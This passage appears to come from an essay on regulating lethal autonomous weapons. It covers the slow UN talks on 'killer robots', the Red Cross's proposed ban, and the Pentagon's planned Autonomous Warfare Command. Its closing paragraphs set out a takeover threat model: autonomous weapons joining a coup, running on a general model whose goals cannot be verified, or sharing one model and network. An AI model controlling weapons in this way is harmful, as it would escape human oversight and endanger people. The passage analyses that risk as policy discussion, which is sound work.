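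The UN talks have gone more slowly. On 21 November 2026, after more than ten years of discussion, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to spend two years developing an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. As News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports, they left open whether it will be legally binding, although 163 states had backed a call in October to negotiate one that is. Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the text uses "develop" because some delegations objected to the word "negotiate". CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) attributes the weak result to opposition from big arms producers such as the United States, Russia and Israel. A treaty without them would leave out some of the countries most likely to build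 robot armies. The slow progress is also discouraging for Aguirre's hope that the talks will lead to agreements on general AI.

Most of the debate in Geneva is about protecting civilians in war, but a weapon that distinguishes soldiers from civilians perfectly could still take part in a coup. The Red Cross's proposal for a binding ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons would do more against takeover, because a strict version might exclude any weapon run by a general model whose goals its makers cannot verify.

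The Pentagon is working to a shorter timetable. Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in early October, and exactly two months later an internal memo set near-term deadlines for establishing it (Vincent 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). If many of the country's most autonomous weapons come under the new command, it will matter a great deal whether they also share one model and one network.
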